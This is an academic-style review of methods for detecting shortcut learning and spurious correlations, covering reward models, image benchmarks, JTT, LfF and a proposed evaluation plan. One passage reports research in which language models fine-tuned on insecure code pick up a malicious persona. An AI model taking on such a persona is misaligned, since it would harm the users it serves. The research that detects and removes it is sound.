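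*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a training method that doesn't require anyone to name these shortcuts. It does require knowing the core qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy and clarity. A language model lists them, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

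According to the paper, ideal counterfactual text is unattainable, and Crome's rewrites only approximate it. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so a reward model could learn from the two versions that longer answers are better. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so the longer one shouldn't score higher. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. This suggests that imperfect rewrites can be useful for training, but it doesn't show which shortcuts the original reward model used.

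Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the shortcut features directly. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or make the tone more neutral in the better answer of each pair. The method then measures the change in the margin, which is the better answer's score minus the other's:

sensitivity = average size of the change in margin + a penalty for edits that reverse the preference

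training weight = 1 − sensitivity, but at least 0.1

Suppose the margin is 0.8 and falls to 0.3 after the rules remove the bullet points. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair counts half as much in training. DynaCF repeats the measurement during training. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, this raised a small model's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1%. Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 66.4%. Whether a pair encourages a shortcut apparently depends on what the model has learned so far.

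DynaCF uses an edit only if it shares enough words with the original. The minimum overlap is 0.55 for ordinary text, 0.75 for code and 0.85 for mathematics, and edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number. If no edit passes, Liu and colleagues set the sensitivity to zero and the pair keeps its full weight. This avoids penalising a pair without evidence during training, but it makes sensitivity misleading as a measurement, because zero can mean either that the model did not respond to the edits or that there were no edits to test.

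The missing cases are unlikely to be random. If two-thirds of an answer is padding, removing it leaves only a third of the words, so the edit would probably fail the overlap check. Yet a length shortcut is especially likely to show up in such heavily padded answers.

### When an edit counts as evidence

First, the edit must have removed the feature, and something other than the network that guided the edit must confirm this. UNMASK's code can verify removal for a word or a count. For an X-ray, the best available check is several independent classifiers or a radiologist. If part of the feature remains, an unchanged prediction is not evidence that the model ignores it.

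The edit must also leave the right answer unchanged. Someone who knows the task should judge this separately for each suspected feature, without seeing the model's predictions. Even if an average of 94% of rewrites across many patterns keep the right answer, most rewrites could still change it for one pattern, such as insults.

The change in the model's output then needs a suitable comparison. The control images in Xing and colleagues' experiment had not been through the generator, so the classifiers may have responded to traces the generator leaves in an image. A closer control would be an X-ray regenerated with its view unchanged, the same image the composition check uses. A classifier trained on balanced data gives another baseline. The output of the balanced pacemaker classifier changed by 0.12, which a user without such a baseline might mistake for evidence of a shortcut.

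Finally, a detector's results should distinguish cases it could not test from cases in which nothing changed. Suppose 40 of 100 answer pairs have a valid edit, and the reward model is sensitive to the edit in 10 of those 40. Counting the other 60 pairs as insensitive gives a rate of 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

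## Benchmarks that could test the assumptions

In the X-ray experiments, researchers could check a measurement because they had set the strength of the correlation themselves. Researchers more often compare methods on a few standard benchmarks, usually scored by worst-group accuracy. A benchmark can expose a false assumption only if its dataset includes cases where the assumption fails. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls for datasets with detailed information about the shortcuts they contain, but that is not enough if every dataset contains the same kind of shortcut, one that fits the detectors' assumptions.

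### How far the benchmarks disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published scores for 22 correction methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced groups, was the second worst on NICO++.

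They propose three requirements for a benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) must do worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one.

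To decide which problems are similar, Bell and colleagues measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)]

The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on small groups. Suppose it gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 0.75 for a waterbird on land, and the ordinary model gives it 0.2. The natural logarithm of 0.75/0.2 is 1.32, which is also the value of K for Waterbirds as a whole. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation between bird type and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

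Both spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference between their K values grows, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ordinary training | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
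| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition against different backgrounds, fails all three requirements. Animals vs. Plants and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI fail only on convergent validity. Animals vs. Plants should fail, because Bell and colleagues built it as a check, with a correlation too hard for a network to exploit. MultiNLI's failure is less certain, because it seems to rest on comparisons with image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues note that K values from different kinds of network are not comparable.

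NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means reweighting made the worst group's labels harder to predict. Its difficulty therefore comes mostly from something other than the spurious correlation, which may explain why its results differ from those on Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the nearest K. On eight datasets, they compared this with choosing the method that had the highest average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Using the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five datasets, counting one tie, but most of the gains were small, and on MetaShift it did 7.7 points worse. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight datasets, was 71.8% with the nearest benchmark, 71.5% with the average over all benchmarks and 72.3% with the average over valid ones. Discarding the invalid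 benchmarks therefore has slightly better support than looking for the closest one.

The advice is also hard to apply to detection. Calculating K requires group labels, which nobody has for an unknown shortcut. K also combines the strength of the correlation, the ease of the shortcut and the difficulty of the task in one number, so two datasets could have the same K even if the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature in only one of them. A benchmark can also be valid in this sense without testing any of the detectors' assumptions, as Waterbirds has the highest convergent validity in the table but seems to satisfy all three assumptions.

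### Correlations like those in ordinary data

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, ask whether benchmark correlations resemble those in data that nobody designed to be biased. They measure each value of the shortcut feature separately. The magnitude of a value a is

KL(P(label), P(label | a)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if knowing a doesn't change the probabilities of the labels. The prevalence is the share of examples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold.

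In the original Waterbirds training set, the magnitude is about 0.96 for water backgrounds and 0.43 for land. With a threshold of 0.1, both count as biased, so the prevalence is 1. In a hypothetical X-ray collection, half the patients are ill and 5% of the X-rays have a tag. Of the tagged X-rays, 90% show ill patients. The tag has a magnitude of 0.51, but its absence has a magnitude of only 0.001, because 48% of the untagged X-rays show ill patients, close to the 50% overall. Only the tag exceeds the threshold, so the prevalence is 0.05. The other 95% are neither shortcut-aligned nor shortcut-conflicting, and Kuang and colleagues call such examples bias-neutral.

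At the same threshold, prevalence is 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large photo collection, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, compared with 1 in the usual benchmarks. For two classes and a two-valued shortcut feature, a very strong bias in both values provably requires the feature to be about as common as the class it accompanies. A tag on 5% of X-rays can't meet that condition if half the patients are ill. However, the evidence about real data comes from a handful of attribute pairs, and one of them, gender and heavy makeup in CelebA, looks much like a benchmark.

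Kuang and colleagues then varied the colours in Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test for ordinary training, LfF, and LfF with their proposed modification.

| Training data | Ordinary training | LfF | Modified LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour indicates its digit 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Only one colour does so | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Each colour indicates its digit 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
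| Colours are unrelated to digits | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

LfF helped only in the first row, the usual benchmark. When one colour was informative, LfF also lowered accuracy on the conflicting images, from 85.2% to 58.0%. Most images in that setting are bias-neutral, so the biased network learns digits from them and soon has a low loss on them. LfF then gives these images low weights, although they are the best ones for learning digits.

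The third row represents weak, rare bias, but whether the bias counts as rare depends on the threshold. Under the paper's formula, each colour in that row has a magnitude of about 0.37, so the prevalence would be 1 at a threshold of 0.1.

The modification shuffles patches of each image before the biased network sees it, which destroys shapes but keeps colours intact. The user doesn't have to know the shortcut, but needs to know what kind of feature the core feature is. For CelebA, where the core feature was hair colour, Kuang and colleagues removed the colour instead. The modification is also less effective when shuffling preserves some of the core feature. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 67.9%, LfF 52.0% and the modified version 57.3%.

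The last row of the table is a control that most benchmarks lack. LfF lost 24 points there by correcting for a shortcut that did not exist, which gives an idea of how much a false alarm can reduce performance.

### Spawrious and the shortcut shared by two classes

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. Because they could generate any combination of breed and background, they could choose exactly which ones appeared in training.

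In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background, such as desert for bulldogs. That background appears in 97% of the breed's images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share another background, such as a beach. In the test images, every breed has a background it never had in training.

In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In the hardest split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A network could get every training image right by using the background to choose the pair of breeds and the dog to choose within the pair, but it would then get every test image wrong. A heatmap of such a network would probably highlight both the dog and the background, and seeing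 the dog highlighted might reassure someone. The training set has no shortcut-conflicting samples for a utility-based detector to find.

Each version has easy, medium and hard splits. After a random search, Lynch and colleagues chose the splits by how well ordinary training did on them. They offer no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. The table compares their scores with those in Roder and Schweighofer's *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). All scores are average accuracies, and all the trained networks are ResNet-50s. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was not trained on Spawrious.

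| Split | Ordinary training, 2023 | Best method, 2023 | Ordinary training, 2026 | Background swapping, 2026 | CLIP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% | 93.3% | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 85.8% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% | 80.4% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
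| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.9% | 74.9% | 85.7% | 92.8% |

No method reached 70% on the hardest split in 2023, so these scores have risen a lot. Worst-group accuracy on that split is still only 64.3% for background swapping and 79.9% for CLIP. CLIP's results show that it can recognise the breeds against these backgrounds, but not whether it would use the shortcut if trained on the correlated images. Accuracy also depends on which pretrained model is used. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports 81% on Spawrious for DINO-v2 and 37% for MoCo-v3.

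The order of difficulty also changed. Ordinary training did worse on the medium split than on the hard one in the many-to-many setting in 2023 and in the one-to-one setting in 2026, so the labels can't be used to rank how easy the shortcut is to learn.

Roder and Schweighofer's other experiment shows how a small change to a benchmark can expose an assumption. They removed the 240 shortcut-conflicting images from the Waterbirds training set, which made the correlation perfect. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for retraining the last layer, and from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Background swapping still reached about 92%. It uses a network trained on 287 images with the birds roughly marked to cut out the birds, then pastes them onto other backgrounds. It doesn't need conflicting samples, but the user must know that the shortcut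 is in the background.

### Scoring the correction instead of the detector

All these scores measure a model after correction, so they are weak evidence about detection. LfF improved accuracy on pictures of human actions even when there were no conflicting samples to find. Conversely, a detector could identify a shortcut correctly without improving the score, because the correction failed. Evaluating detection requires measuring how often a detector misses shortcuts and how often it raises false alarms.

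The closest existing tests come from research on error slices, groups of examples on which a model does unusually badly. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers in this area mostly report Precision@k, the share of a predicted slice's top k examples that belong to the true slice. They avoid recall because predicted slices may split or merge the true ones. A detector whose top ten examples include nine of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set has a Precision@10 of 0.9, even if it misses the other 47.

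Precision@k can also hide false alarms. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) plants a correlation between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung in X-rays. The method returns up to five slices, and the study reports only the one with the highest Precision@10. Someone who didn't know which correlation had been planted would have to investigate every slice returned.

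The model may also not do badly on the planted slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses dcbench, a collection of 886 test settings, 520 of them with planted correlations. In some of the supposedly bad slices, the model did better than it did overall. A detector would be right to leave those slices out, but a naive score would count them as misses.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, come much closer to what is needed. They generate pictures of simple shapes and train networks to say whether a square is present. To create a blindspot, they mislabel every training image with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. They then confirm that the network is almost always wrong inside the blindspots and right outside them. Since they know every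 blindspot, they can calculate two rates:

- The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the detector covers.
- The false discovery rate is the share of reported blindspots that don't match any true one.

They point out that nobody can calculate the false discovery rate without a complete list of the true blindspots. They also independently vary the number of blindspots and the number of features that define them, to estimate the effect of each.

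This design has some gaps as a test of shortcut detectors. Wrong labels create the blindspots, so the experiment does not test whether shortcuts are easier to learn. Every network has between one and three blindspots, so the experiment cannot show what a detector reports when there are none. The false discovery rate also leaves out cases in which the detector found no true blindspot, and those could contain many false alarms.

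A detector can also do well when scored by dataset but worse when scored by class. The time-series detector in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* flagged no clean datasets. But when one class in a dataset had a shortcut, it was right about only 83% of the classes without one. A user trying to find which class to repair would get false alarms that the dataset-level score doesn't count.

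### A test plan

The following plan is a synthesis. It combines parts of the published experiments, none of which covers all of it.

The experimenters generate the images themselves, so they know the core and shortcut features and can make exact counterfactuals. For each setting, they train 40 models with the planted correlation and 40 without it. They edit the shortcut feature in test images to measure how strongly each model relies on it. They keep models with intermediate reliance, which the blinded tests on X-rays left out.

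Each detector examines every model without access to these measurements. It can name a shortcut, report none or report that it could not test the model. Some utility-based detectors return only a set of examples, which counts as a detection if it overlaps enough with the conflicting samples. The experimenters use separate models to decide beforehand how much overlap is enough and how much reliance on a shortcut counts as use.

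They start from a baseline like Waterbirds and change one factor at a time:

| Factor | Settings | Assumption tested | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ease | Shortcut much easier, slightly easier, equally hard or harder to learn than the core feature | Ease | Models rely on the shortcut although they learned the core feature first |
| Correlation strength | 75%, 95%, 99% and 100% | Ease, with its added requirement of conflicting samples | Models still rely on the shortcut at 100%, but detectors that found it at 95% miss it |
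| Number of shortcuts | One, two or four, and one shared by two classes | Ease, in the form that whatever a model learns first reveals its shortcuts | The detector finds one shortcut and misses another that the model also uses |
| Visibility and location | Tag in a corner, tag on the object, tint, blur | Explanation | Reliance is the same, but the explanation reveals only the tag in the corner |
| User's knowledge | Told the shortcut, told that there may be one, told nothing | Explanation, including recognition by a person | Only informed users find the shortcut from the same explanations |
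| Counterfactual quality | Exact edits, generated edits, edits with a known side effect, none | Counterfactual | Exact edits separate models that use the shortcut from those that don't, but the edits available in practice do not |

To measure how easy each feature is to learn, independently of how harmful it is, the experimenters train separate networks on each one without the correlation. They also record which feature each main model learns first.

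Testing the effect of correlation strength requires two series of experiments. The first keeps the number of training images fixed, as in Biased-MNIST, so a stronger correlation leaves fewer conflicting samples. The second keeps the number of conflicting samples fixed, so a stronger correlation requires more images. With 60 conflicting samples, for example, a 90% correlation requires 600 images and a 99% correlation requires 6,000. An effect that appears in both series is probably due to the correlation itself. A third series could vary how many images have the feature at all, as Kuang and colleagues did with colours and Bacha and George did with a patch on pictures of dogs.

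For an illustration with invented numbers, take the first row and a detector that uses early training errors.

| Models | Rely on the shortcut | Detector names it | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a much easier shortcut | 36 | 33 | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| 40 with a harder shortcut | 30 | 12 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

On the 40 models without a planted correlation, the detector raises 4 false alarms, or 10%. The difference in misses is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3% to 22% and 42% to 75%.

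This shows that the detector does worse on the harder shortcut, but not that the order of learning is the reason. Suppose 25 of the 30 models in the second row learned the core feature first, and the detector missed 17 of them. The other five learned the shortcut first, and the detector missed one. The ease assumption would then be false for the 25 models, and the detector would seem to depend on that assumption. If the detector had instead found 20 of the 25, it would not need the assumption. The experimenters would also have to compare models that rely on the shortcut to a similar degree, since weaker reliance may be harder to detect whatever the order of learning.

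Suppose one model in ten has a shortcut. At these error rates, testing 1,000 models would produce about 92 correct reports and 90 false alarms if the shortcuts are of the easy kind. If they are of the harder kind, it would produce 40 correct reports and the same 90 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of the reports would be wrong.

Changing one factor at a time keeps the number of models to train manageable. Varying user knowledge or counterfactual quality requires no new models. With four settings for each of the other four factors, this design needs 13 combinations and 1,040 models, while covering every combination would take 20,480 models. Changing one factor at a time would miss interactions, such as a tint that detectors find only when the correlation is strong. Drawing each factor at random, as Plumb and colleagues do, would reveal some of these.

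The experimenters should then repeat the most informative settings with real photographs, as Plumb and colleagues did with COCO. False alarms are harder to count in real photographs because a detector may report a real shortcut that nobody planted, like the background colour that SpRAy may have found in the small CelebA sample.

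## Why the assumptions are seldom stated

Running tests like these first requires knowing what each detector assumes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that authors rarely state these assumptions, but it gives no count of papers. Ten papers suggest that this claim is only partly right.

### Ten papers

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of that name (JTT). *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic. It ranks packet fields, such as IP addresses and timestamps, by how much each one reveals about the label.

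Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, study language models that pick up something unintended when developers train them further on a narrow task. For example, a model trained on insecure code may also pick up a malicious persona. They look for the persona in the strongest direction of the change in the model's weights.

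| Paper | Main assumption | Where it appears | How the authors test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues (LfF) | The shortcut is easier to learn | First observation | Swap the target and the shortcut feature |
| Yang and colleagues (SPARE) | The spurious feature has little noise for its size | Formal condition | Proof in a simplified model, then benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues (JTT) | A restricted network fits shortcut-aligned groups first | "Key empirical observation" | Count which groups the first network gets wrong |
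| Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | The spurious factor dominates the weight change | Three numbered assumptions | Check that one direction stands out |
| Wang and colleagues | Shortcuts are among the fields most associated with the label | "Intuition", with a partial argument | Mask or transform suspected fields |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues (SpRAy) | Heatmaps show what the model uses | Observation that one technique followed a network's strategy and another did not | Remove and add the copyright tag |
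| Delzer and Bender (labelling with SpRAy) | Each group forms its own cluster | Limitation | Compare the labels with the true groups |
| Kumar and colleagues | The data determine each attribute's effect | Formal condition and limitation | Include data that break the condition |
| Zheng and Makar | The data fit a certain kind of causal graph | Formal condition | Plant shortcuts that fit the graph |
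| Karlsson and Krijthe | Mechanisms vary independently and influences don't cancel out | Formal condition | Simulate cases close to cancellation |

All ten papers state their main assumption somewhere, and five make it a formal condition. However, the ten are not a random sample. Six are among the 26 detectors in the survey's overview, and those six include all three of its causality-based detectors but only one of its ten explanation-based ones. The complaint that assumptions are seldom stated may be fairer for explanation-based methods.

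A paper can also state an assumption without justifying it. Liu and colleagues stated the assumption behind JTT and listed the reason it holds on their datasets as an open question. LaBonte and Muthukumar later called the assumptions behind several mitigation methods, including JTT, "tenuous".

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues are the most explicit. They prove a lower bound on how well their method recovers the spurious direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out a noise term that shrinks with more data, the bound is

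1 − 2m / (a√r)

where a is the average strength of the spurious factor's push on the weights, m is the strength of the task's push and r measures how varied the task is. If the spurious push is ten times as strong as the task's and r is 4, the bound is 0.9. If the two are equally strong, it is 0, which every direction satisfies. They point out themselves that the bound becomes vacuous when the assumptions fail, and they regard this as an advantage. But the algorithm still returns a direction in that case, and a user can't measure a and m separately to find out whether the guarantee applies.

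Secondary assumptions are easier to overlook. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods advertised as needing no group labels "implicitly assume" that every combination of class and shortcut feature appears in training. The paper tests this with photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects, using a training set that contains every shape and every colour but not every pairing. Most existing methods did no better than ordinary training. Reweighting can't help with a missing pairing, because there are no examples to weight.

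None of the ten papers explains why an assumption went unstated or untested. The practices described below are documented, but their effect on what authors state is an inference.

### Assumptions inside definitions

Authors who treat ease of learning as part of the definition of a shortcut have no reason to list it as an assumption. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) come close to this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They write that a shortcut feature "should be easy to learn" and should also lead to wrong answers, but their formal definition covers only the model's mistaken reliance on the feature.

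The definition compares pairs of inputs. Take coloured digits, where the class depends on the digit. For pairs of the same class but different colours, let S_colour be the share that the model puts in one class minus the share that belongs in one class. Let S_digit be the same difference for pairs of different classes but the same colour. The shortcut bias is

(S_digit − S_colour) / 2.

A model that uses only colour separates every pair of the same class and joins every pair of different classes, so S_colour is −1, S_digit is 1 and the bias is 1. A model that uses only the digit has a bias of 0. The order in which the model learned the two features does not affect the bias.

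Without the requirement that shortcuts be easy to learn, the definition is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has at least one shortcut feature under this definition. They then limit the rest of their analysis to shortcuts that typically emerge early in training, which brings back the requirement through the choice of cases.

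In Learning from Failure, Nam and colleagues build a different assumption into their definition. They call a dataset biased only if the irrelevant attribute leaves almost no uncertainty about the label. With ten equally common classes and 99% of examples aligned, the remaining uncertainty is 0.11 bits out of 3.32. With 75% aligned, it is 1.60 bits, so the dataset would not count as biased even if a model relied on the correlation.

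Definitions can't fully explain why the assumptions are seldom stated. Nam and colleagues leave ease of learning out of their definition, which is why they could discover benign biases. The survey's definition leaves it out too, and the survey adds that models sometimes learn shortcuts that are not inherently easier to learn than the relevant features.

### Tests in which the assumption holds

Authors are unlikely to notice an assumption that holds in all their tests. Nam and colleagues evaluated LfF only on the malignant versions of their two artificial datasets, in which colour or distortion is the shortcut feature.

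In an appendix, they did vary the difficulty of the shortcut feature by changing the noise in the colours and the severity of the distortions. But ordinary training scored between 49.7% and 51.0% on Colored MNIST at all four difficulty levels, far below the 96.4% it reached on uncorrelated data. The colour bias therefore stayed malignant, so the experiment never reached the point where LfF should stop working.

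The mildest distortions might have come closer, but the appendix's figures for them are inconsistent. It lists an accuracy on conflicting images of 43.8% for LfF and 44.2% for ordinary training, which would mean that LfF did not help. Conflicting images make up nine-tenths of the balanced test, so 44.2% on them implies an overall accuracy of at least 39.8%, but the appendix lists 35.4%.

Other authors have deliberately included unfavourable data. Kumar and colleagues, for example, included text with a hidden common cause, which violates their own condition. A convenient benchmark makes it easy to leave an assumption untested, but researchers can still choose to test it.

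### What validation labels can hide

JTT trains its networks without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used these labels on a validation set to choose settings such as the number of epochs. They also tried choosing the settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, group labels |
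|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training, with settings chosen using group labels, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Both methods scored lower than this when their settings were chosen without group labels. The methods need few labels, and JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images. But whoever labels the images must already know the shortcut, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

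Validation labels let researchers pick the settings in which the assumption works best. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when its first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with much shorter or longer training. JTT also multiplies the weight of the examples that the first network misclassified, and a multiplier of 1 makes it the same as ordinary training. If those errors had nothing to do with the shortcut, tuning could select a multiplier of 1, and the failure of the assumption would look like a tie with ordinary training.

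A good final score can also hide poor detection. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each Waterbirds group is among the images that JTT flags. Combined with the group sizes, their figures imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Flagged by JTT | Images in training set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 69 | 184 |
| Waterbird on water | 136 | 1,057 |
| Landbird on land | 4 | 3,498 |

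More than half of the images JTT flags are shortcut-aligned, and it misses about half of the 240 shortcut-conflicting images. The Jaccard score between the two sets is about 0.31. Liu and colleagues suspect that JTT flags waterbirds on water because waterbirds are rare. When they removed these images from the flagged set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's success on this benchmark therefore seems to come from correcting the shortage of waterbirds, which has little to do with how easy the background is to learn.

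*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against this explanation. Its method, TAB, identifies spurious samples from the whole training history of a helper network. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy without any group labels or model selection. If this holds widely, utility-based detection can work without validation labels, at least where the shortcut affects the training history.

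Tsirigotis and colleagues also replace the validation labels. They train a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained without labels, and treat its predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut feature. They use this stand-in both to train the final model and to choose its settings, so both steps depend on the assumption that the shortcut is easy to learn. If the classifier has learned the core feature instead, the same error affects training and validation, and the validation score may not reveal it.

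### A person fills the gap

Many detectors end with a person deciding whether a feature is legitimate. Even Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who give three formal assumptions and a theorem, advise users to inspect the directions found and make a "domain-informed judgment" about removing them. Wang and colleagues rely on knowledge of network protocols to sort the highest-ranked fields into types, such as those that leak the label because of how the data were collected.

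A knowledgeable reviewer can make a detector look better than it is. The reviewer can discard false alarms but can't recover a shortcut the detector never listed. If researchers report only the reviewed results, readers won't learn how many suggestions were wrong, and the missed shortcuts may go unnoticed. Separate results for the detector alone and for reviewers who don't know the shortcut would show how much a knowledgeable reviewer contributes.

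This reason fits explanation-based detectors best. LfF and SPARE reweight the data without anyone having to approve the examples. LfF still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to decide whether the dataset has the kind of bias it targets. That decision may be the hardest part when the shortcut is unknown, although Nam and colleagues make it sound easy by describing it as a yes-or-no question.

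### Separate vocabularies

Delzer and Bender describe a field split between communities that study the same problem under names such as shortcut learning, simplicity bias, Clever Hans and distributionally robust optimization. They write that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. For instance, Nam and colleagues' LfF paper doesn't cite SpRAy, which came out a year earlier. An assumption that everyone in one community takes for granted may never reach readers in another.

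Even an explicitly stated assumption can be ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues use "confounder" to mean a common cause of an attribute and the label, while Delzer and Bender use it to mean the shortcut feature itself, such as a watermark. "We assume that there is no hidden confounder" would mean different things in the two papers. The survey recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning.

The communities overlap somewhat. Kumar and colleagues compared their causal method with JTT and with a method that uses several environments, and they discuss Zheng and Makar's detector. Counting citations between the communities before and after surveys brought them together would show how much the division matters. If papers that cite widely omit their assumptions as often as other papers do, vocabulary is probably not the cause.

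### From finding to background

Later authors can also turn a qualified finding into a general premise. Wang and colleagues summarise LfF as "assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features", without mentioning the benign biases that Nam and colleagues also found. The summary describes LfF's premise accurately, but a reader could mistake that premise for a property of all shortcuts.

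Wang and colleagues' argument also doesn't fully support their premise. They reason that a field used as a shortcut must share some information with the label, and conclude that shortcuts should appear near the top of their ranking, but a shortcut may share very little. In the X-ray collection used to illustrate prevalence, 5% of the images have a tag and 90% of those show ill patients, so the tag and the label share only about 0.03 bits of information. A shadow on the lung that matches the label 75% of the time shares 0.19 bits. A short list of top-ranked features might include the shadow and leave out the tag, even though the tag predicts the label better on the X-rays that have one.

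The argument can fail even for "some" information if a model combines features. A shortcut that depended on two entries jointly, like the XOR label in LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, would score zero on each entry separately.

Researchers sometimes question even an often-repeated assumption. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove, for a particular case, that models learn spurious features faster, instead of assuming it. Qiu and colleagues built datasets on which methods based on this assumption fail.

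### A statement for Learning from Failure

An adequate statement of a detector's assumptions covers the data, the network and the user. It gives the evidence for each assumption and describes what the detector returns when one fails. LfF is a good example because the original paper reports much of what is needed and later experiments supply more.

| What to state | Statement for LfF |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the output | A high weight marks an example that the biased network finds harder than the debiased one does. It does not identify the shortcut or show that the easy feature is irrelevant. |
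| Order of learning | The network must learn the shortcut feature before the core feature. Swapping the attributes in two kinds of dataset supported this, but the authors ran LfF only on the malignant versions. |
| Conflicting samples | The training data should contain some. The controlled tests used between 0.5% and 5%. |
| Other sources of difficulty | Wrong labels must be very rare. Ahn and Yun found that LfF did worse than ordinary training even with a small share of them. |
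| Training | The biased network needs a loss that favours easy examples. With ordinary cross-entropy, LfF brought no improvement on Colored MNIST. |
| User's knowledge | The user must have reason to believe that the data contain a bias of this kind. |
| Result if a condition fails | LfF still returns weights, without a warning. On digits with unrelated colours, Kuang and colleagues found that it did much worse than ordinary training. |
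| Available check | If the bias is malignant, the losses on aligned and conflicting examples separate early in training. Plotting them requires group labels. |

The last row is the weakest part of the statement, because someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no group labels. Average accuracy can't replace worst-group accuracy, because it can drop after a successful correction as well as after a false alarm. On Waterbirds, LfF had lower average accuracy than ordinary training (91.2% versus 97.3%) but higher worst-group accuracy.

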